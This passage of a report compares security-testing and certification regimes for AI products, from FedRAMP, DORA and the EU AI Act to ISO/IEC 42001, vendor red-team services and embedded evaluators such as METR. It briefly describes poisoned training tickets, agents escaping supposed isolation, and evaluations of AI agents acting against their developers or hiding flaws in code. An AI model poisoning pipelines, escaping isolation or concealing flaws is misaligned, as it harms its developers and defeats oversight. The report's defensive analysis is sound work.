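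In June 2026, however, FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) announced that the programme was removing nearly all its own guidance on NIST's controls, along with most of the values it had set for the blanks in them. It argued that a minimum also becomes a maximum, so providers required to scan every 30 days scan only that often, even if they scan their other products daily.

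FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) now covers penetration testing. It becomes mandatory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. Providers must look for vulnerabilities with "appropriate techniques", such as penetration testing, bug bounties and supply chain monitoring. It does not require a phishing exercise. It also advises providers not to weaken their security to make an assessment easier, which is hard to reconcile with the old instruction to let simulated phishing emails past the filter.

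FedRAMP's control set still includes some stricter requirements, which vary by certificate class. Class D has the most controls. Classes B to D require penetration testing, but only Classes C and D require an independent testing team and red team exercises. The provider decides what the red team exercise contains, so it might leave out staff. The control set does not include facility testing. Class D providers must also record who is responsible for each component.

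FedRAMP's argument about minimums is persuasive for the frequency of scans but weaker for phishing, because a provider that chooses its own techniques can leave out any that involve staff. Dropping a yearly phishing exercise may still lose little, because it mostly confirms that someone will click. The requirement to explain a refusal was probably more useful, because the agency could question the explanation.

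The new rules suit a model that changes every week better than an annual test does. Providers should automatically check samples of anything new or significantly changed. Class D providers should check components whose state is likely to drift for vulnerabilities at least every seven days, and Class C providers at least every 14. Providers must also treat a failure of their detection process as a vulnerability. If the shop sold its assistant as a certified cloud service and its checks missed the ticket export, an assessor could cite that rule.

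FedRAMP 20x will replace these control sets. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, the programme will stop accepting new certificates based on them on 11 June 2027, though existing certificates will stay valid until at least the end of 2028.

### Red team tests of financial firms

The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU framework* (2025) describes red team tests of financial firms that cover staff as well as technology. Testers copy the methods of real attackers on live production systems. They target the firm's critical functions and the "people, processes and technologies" that support them, so one team can start with a phishing email and go on to attack a payment system.

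The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law, requires selected firms to carry out such tests at least every three years, according to the legal news site Regulation Tomorrow. The ECB oversees the tests of the largest banks, using TIBER-EU. DORA requires those banks to hire outside testers.

Detailed EU rules for the tests came into force in July 2025. *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full*, an unofficial guide, gives 12 weeks as the minimum length of the attack phase. That is 60 working days, more than six times the length of Snyk's longer AI test. After the attack phase ends, the red team has four weeks to write its report, and attackers and defenders must go through the attack together within ten weeks, which is known as purple teaming.

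DORA requires more than a narrow test of an AI product, but the test it requires would be a poor substitute for a code review or a pipeline test. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a fraud detector every week on its analysts' decisions. A red team can achieve its goal by reaching the payment system through an employee's laptop, without examining the training data. Even if the test covers the fraud detector, the next one may be three years later, after the bank has produced about 156 new versions of the model.

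A bank can ask for more. The testing firm SRLabs, according to *AI Security*, its description of its services, offers exercises under this standard in which the AI system is either the target or the attackers' way in. It sells reviews of the machine-learning pipeline separately.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring evidence about the training pipeline. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them resilient to attack, including, where appropriate, through measures against poisoned training data and tampered pre-trained components. A test of the chat window alone provides little evidence about either. But the article does not require a penetration test, so a provider might rely on signed weights and records of its data sources instead.

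Most providers have time to prepare because an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

SRLabs begins its work on the Act by checking whether the Act covers the client's system, under which article and in what role. The shop's assistant answers questions about kettles and refunds, which is unlikely to count as high-risk, so Article 15 would probably never apply to it. The Act's transparency duties, which have applied since 2 August 2026, would require the shop to tell customers that they are talking to an AI, but they don't require a security test.

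Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing. It separately requires them to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The law therefore covers their premises, though it does not specify that anyone should try to break in. A developer that had only tested its model's answers would have evidence that it met the first requirement, but hardly any that it met the second. The Act's Code of Practice, which developers can follow voluntarily, includes a part on security.

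### Certification of AI management

Companies also seek certificates that no law requires, such as certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, including who is responsible for a system and how the organisation assesses risks. An auditor can judge much of that from policies, records and interviews. At the shop, the auditor might ask who approves a new model version and look at the last ten approvals, but a poisoned ticket could go undetected through all ten.

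SRLabs refuses ISO/IEC 42001 certification work that isn't backed by technical testing. The firm earns its money from such testing, but its objection is fair because management audits and attacks reveal different problems. An audit might well find that nobody is responsible for the ticket export, which testers at the chat window would be unlikely to learn.

Test reports sometimes mention the same standard. Snyk maps its findings to ISO 42001 and several other frameworks. The mapping helps a client see which requirements a flaw affects, but it does not certify the client.

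The table compares the instruments. The last column asks whether an ordinary penetration test of the deployed AI product would be enough.

| Instrument | Source code | Training pipeline | Premises | Staff | Is a narrow test enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's catalogue | Separate control | General controls only | Optional facility test | Exercises under training | Yes for CA-8, if the organisation chose that scope |
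| FedRAMP's 2022 guidance | No review required in the test | Not mentioned | Limits agreed, no mandatory attack | Mandatory phishing | No |
| FedRAMP's 2026 rules | Provider chooses the technique | Provider chooses, if it is part of the service | No facility test | Only if the provider's red team exercise includes them | Only in part |
| DORA and TIBER-EU | If the attack leads there | If the attack leads there | If the scenario includes them | Part of the test | No |
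| AI Act, Article 15 | No test prescribed | Measures against poisoning, where appropriate | Not specified | Not specified | Not alone |
| AI Act, Article 55 | No test prescribed | Protection of the model | Protection of physical infrastructure | Not specified | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management of risks | Management of risks | Management of risks | Management of risks | It is neither required nor enough |

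### What AI developers commission

Developers of the most capable models face attackers whom a nine-day test can't imitate. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the US research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers a developer could withstand. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, level 3 to stop criminal groups and insiders as well, and level 5 to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A small test team can prove that a developer falls short of a level by copying a dummy weights file. If the team fails, it has shown only that attackers with the same skills and time would probably fail too.

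OpenAI announced in 2025 that it was working with SpecterOps, the firm that analysed the Drift breach, on simulated attacks against its corporate, cloud and production systems. This work covers far more than a test of ChatGPT would. Customers can't tell from the announcement what the testers found or whether they tried to reach the model weights.

Smaller companies can buy a version of this. SRLabs reviews the AI agents that a client runs internally, along with training infrastructure, build machines and developers' coding assistants. Its testers check what a supposedly isolated agent can reach. An agent without internet access may still be able to reach an internal store of software packages that has it. They also check what one automated job can write that a later job will accept without checking. In the shop's case, this would include the ticket export and the fine-tuning job.

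SRLabs examines the model last, after exposed services, accounts and the surrounding application. In a case it published, a company's public AI assistant had a debugging mode left on. That led to administrator passwords and then to the assistant's identity tokens, without anyone attacking the model. The firm stresses that this is one case and does not show how common the problem is, but it is a useful warning for a client whose testers spend all their time writing prompts.

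Even this firm turns down work on the security of pre-training at the largest developers. A developer that wanted such a test would need to find a more specialised team or build one.

### Embedded evaluators

Several AI developers now let outsiders work inside their companies, but mainly to judge model safety. Early in 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk that AI agents used inside these companies would act against their developers' wishes. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer.

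The access has since grown. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

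An evaluator of this kind might ask whether a coding agent would hide a flaw in the software it writes, while a security tester would ask whether a stranger could steal an engineer's password and copy the weights. The evaluator starts with an account provided by the company, so the work doesn't show how hard it is for an attacker to get one, whether the guards would stop an intruder, or whether the support staff would believe a false phone call. SRLabs, a security testing firm, makes the same distinction and declines work that is mainly about a model's alignment.

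The two kinds of work overlap because an agent that acts against its developer resembles a dishonest employee, and the same limits on access would restrain both. If an evaluator finds that an agent can read stored weights, that finding also matters to the security team. The developer could give it to penetration testers as the starting point for an assumed-breach test.

But outsiders may never read about such a weakness, because a company has good reason to redact an open security hole from a public report, at least until it fixes the hole. An evaluator's report that mentions no security problems is therefore weak evidence that the evaluator found none. The arrangement also creates accounts that attackers could try to steal, so the company should include the evaluators in its phishing tests, with their employers' consent.

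### What a customer can infer from an attestation letter

Most customers of a company like the shop will not see an evaluator's report or the full results of a penetration test. They may get an attestation letter, such as the one Snyk issues after retesting the client's fixes.

A customer can reasonably conclude from the letter that outside testers examined the product and that the repairs they rechecked worked, but the letter may not show how many flaws remain. Suppose Snyk's testers found eight flaws in the support assistant and the shop repaired six. A letter confirming the six repairs would be true, but a reader could easily think the testers had found only six flaws.

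Snyk's service does not include testing premises or deceiving staff, and the agreed scope may also leave out training data. The client provides the test environment and must make sure it resembles the real one, so the result depends on how closely the two match.

Snyk asks clients to tell the relevant internal teams when testing will happen. This prevents false alarms, but it also means the test can't show whether those teams would notice a real intruder.

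The letter also ages quickly. After four months, it would describe a model about 17 versions old.

A customer can ask for the missing information without demanding the full report, which the shop might refuse to share because it could help an attacker.

| What the customer wants to know | What the letter supports | What to ask the shop for |
|---|---|---|
| Did outsiders test the product? | Yes | Dates and number of testing days |
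| Did the repairs work? | Yes, for those that the testers rechecked | The number of findings still open, by severity |
| Did anyone test the fine-tuning? | Unknown | The scope page and the limitation statement |
| Did anyone test the staff or offices? | Not as part of this service | Dates of any separate tests |
| Does the result apply to today's model? | Unknown | The model version tested and the checks on later versions |
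| Would the shop notice an intruder? | No evidence | Results of a test that the defenders didn't expect |

The scope page is the most useful of these and the hardest to justify withholding, because a list of tested systems seldom helps an attacker much. If the shop won't share it, the customer should assume that the testers saw only the chat page and the API.
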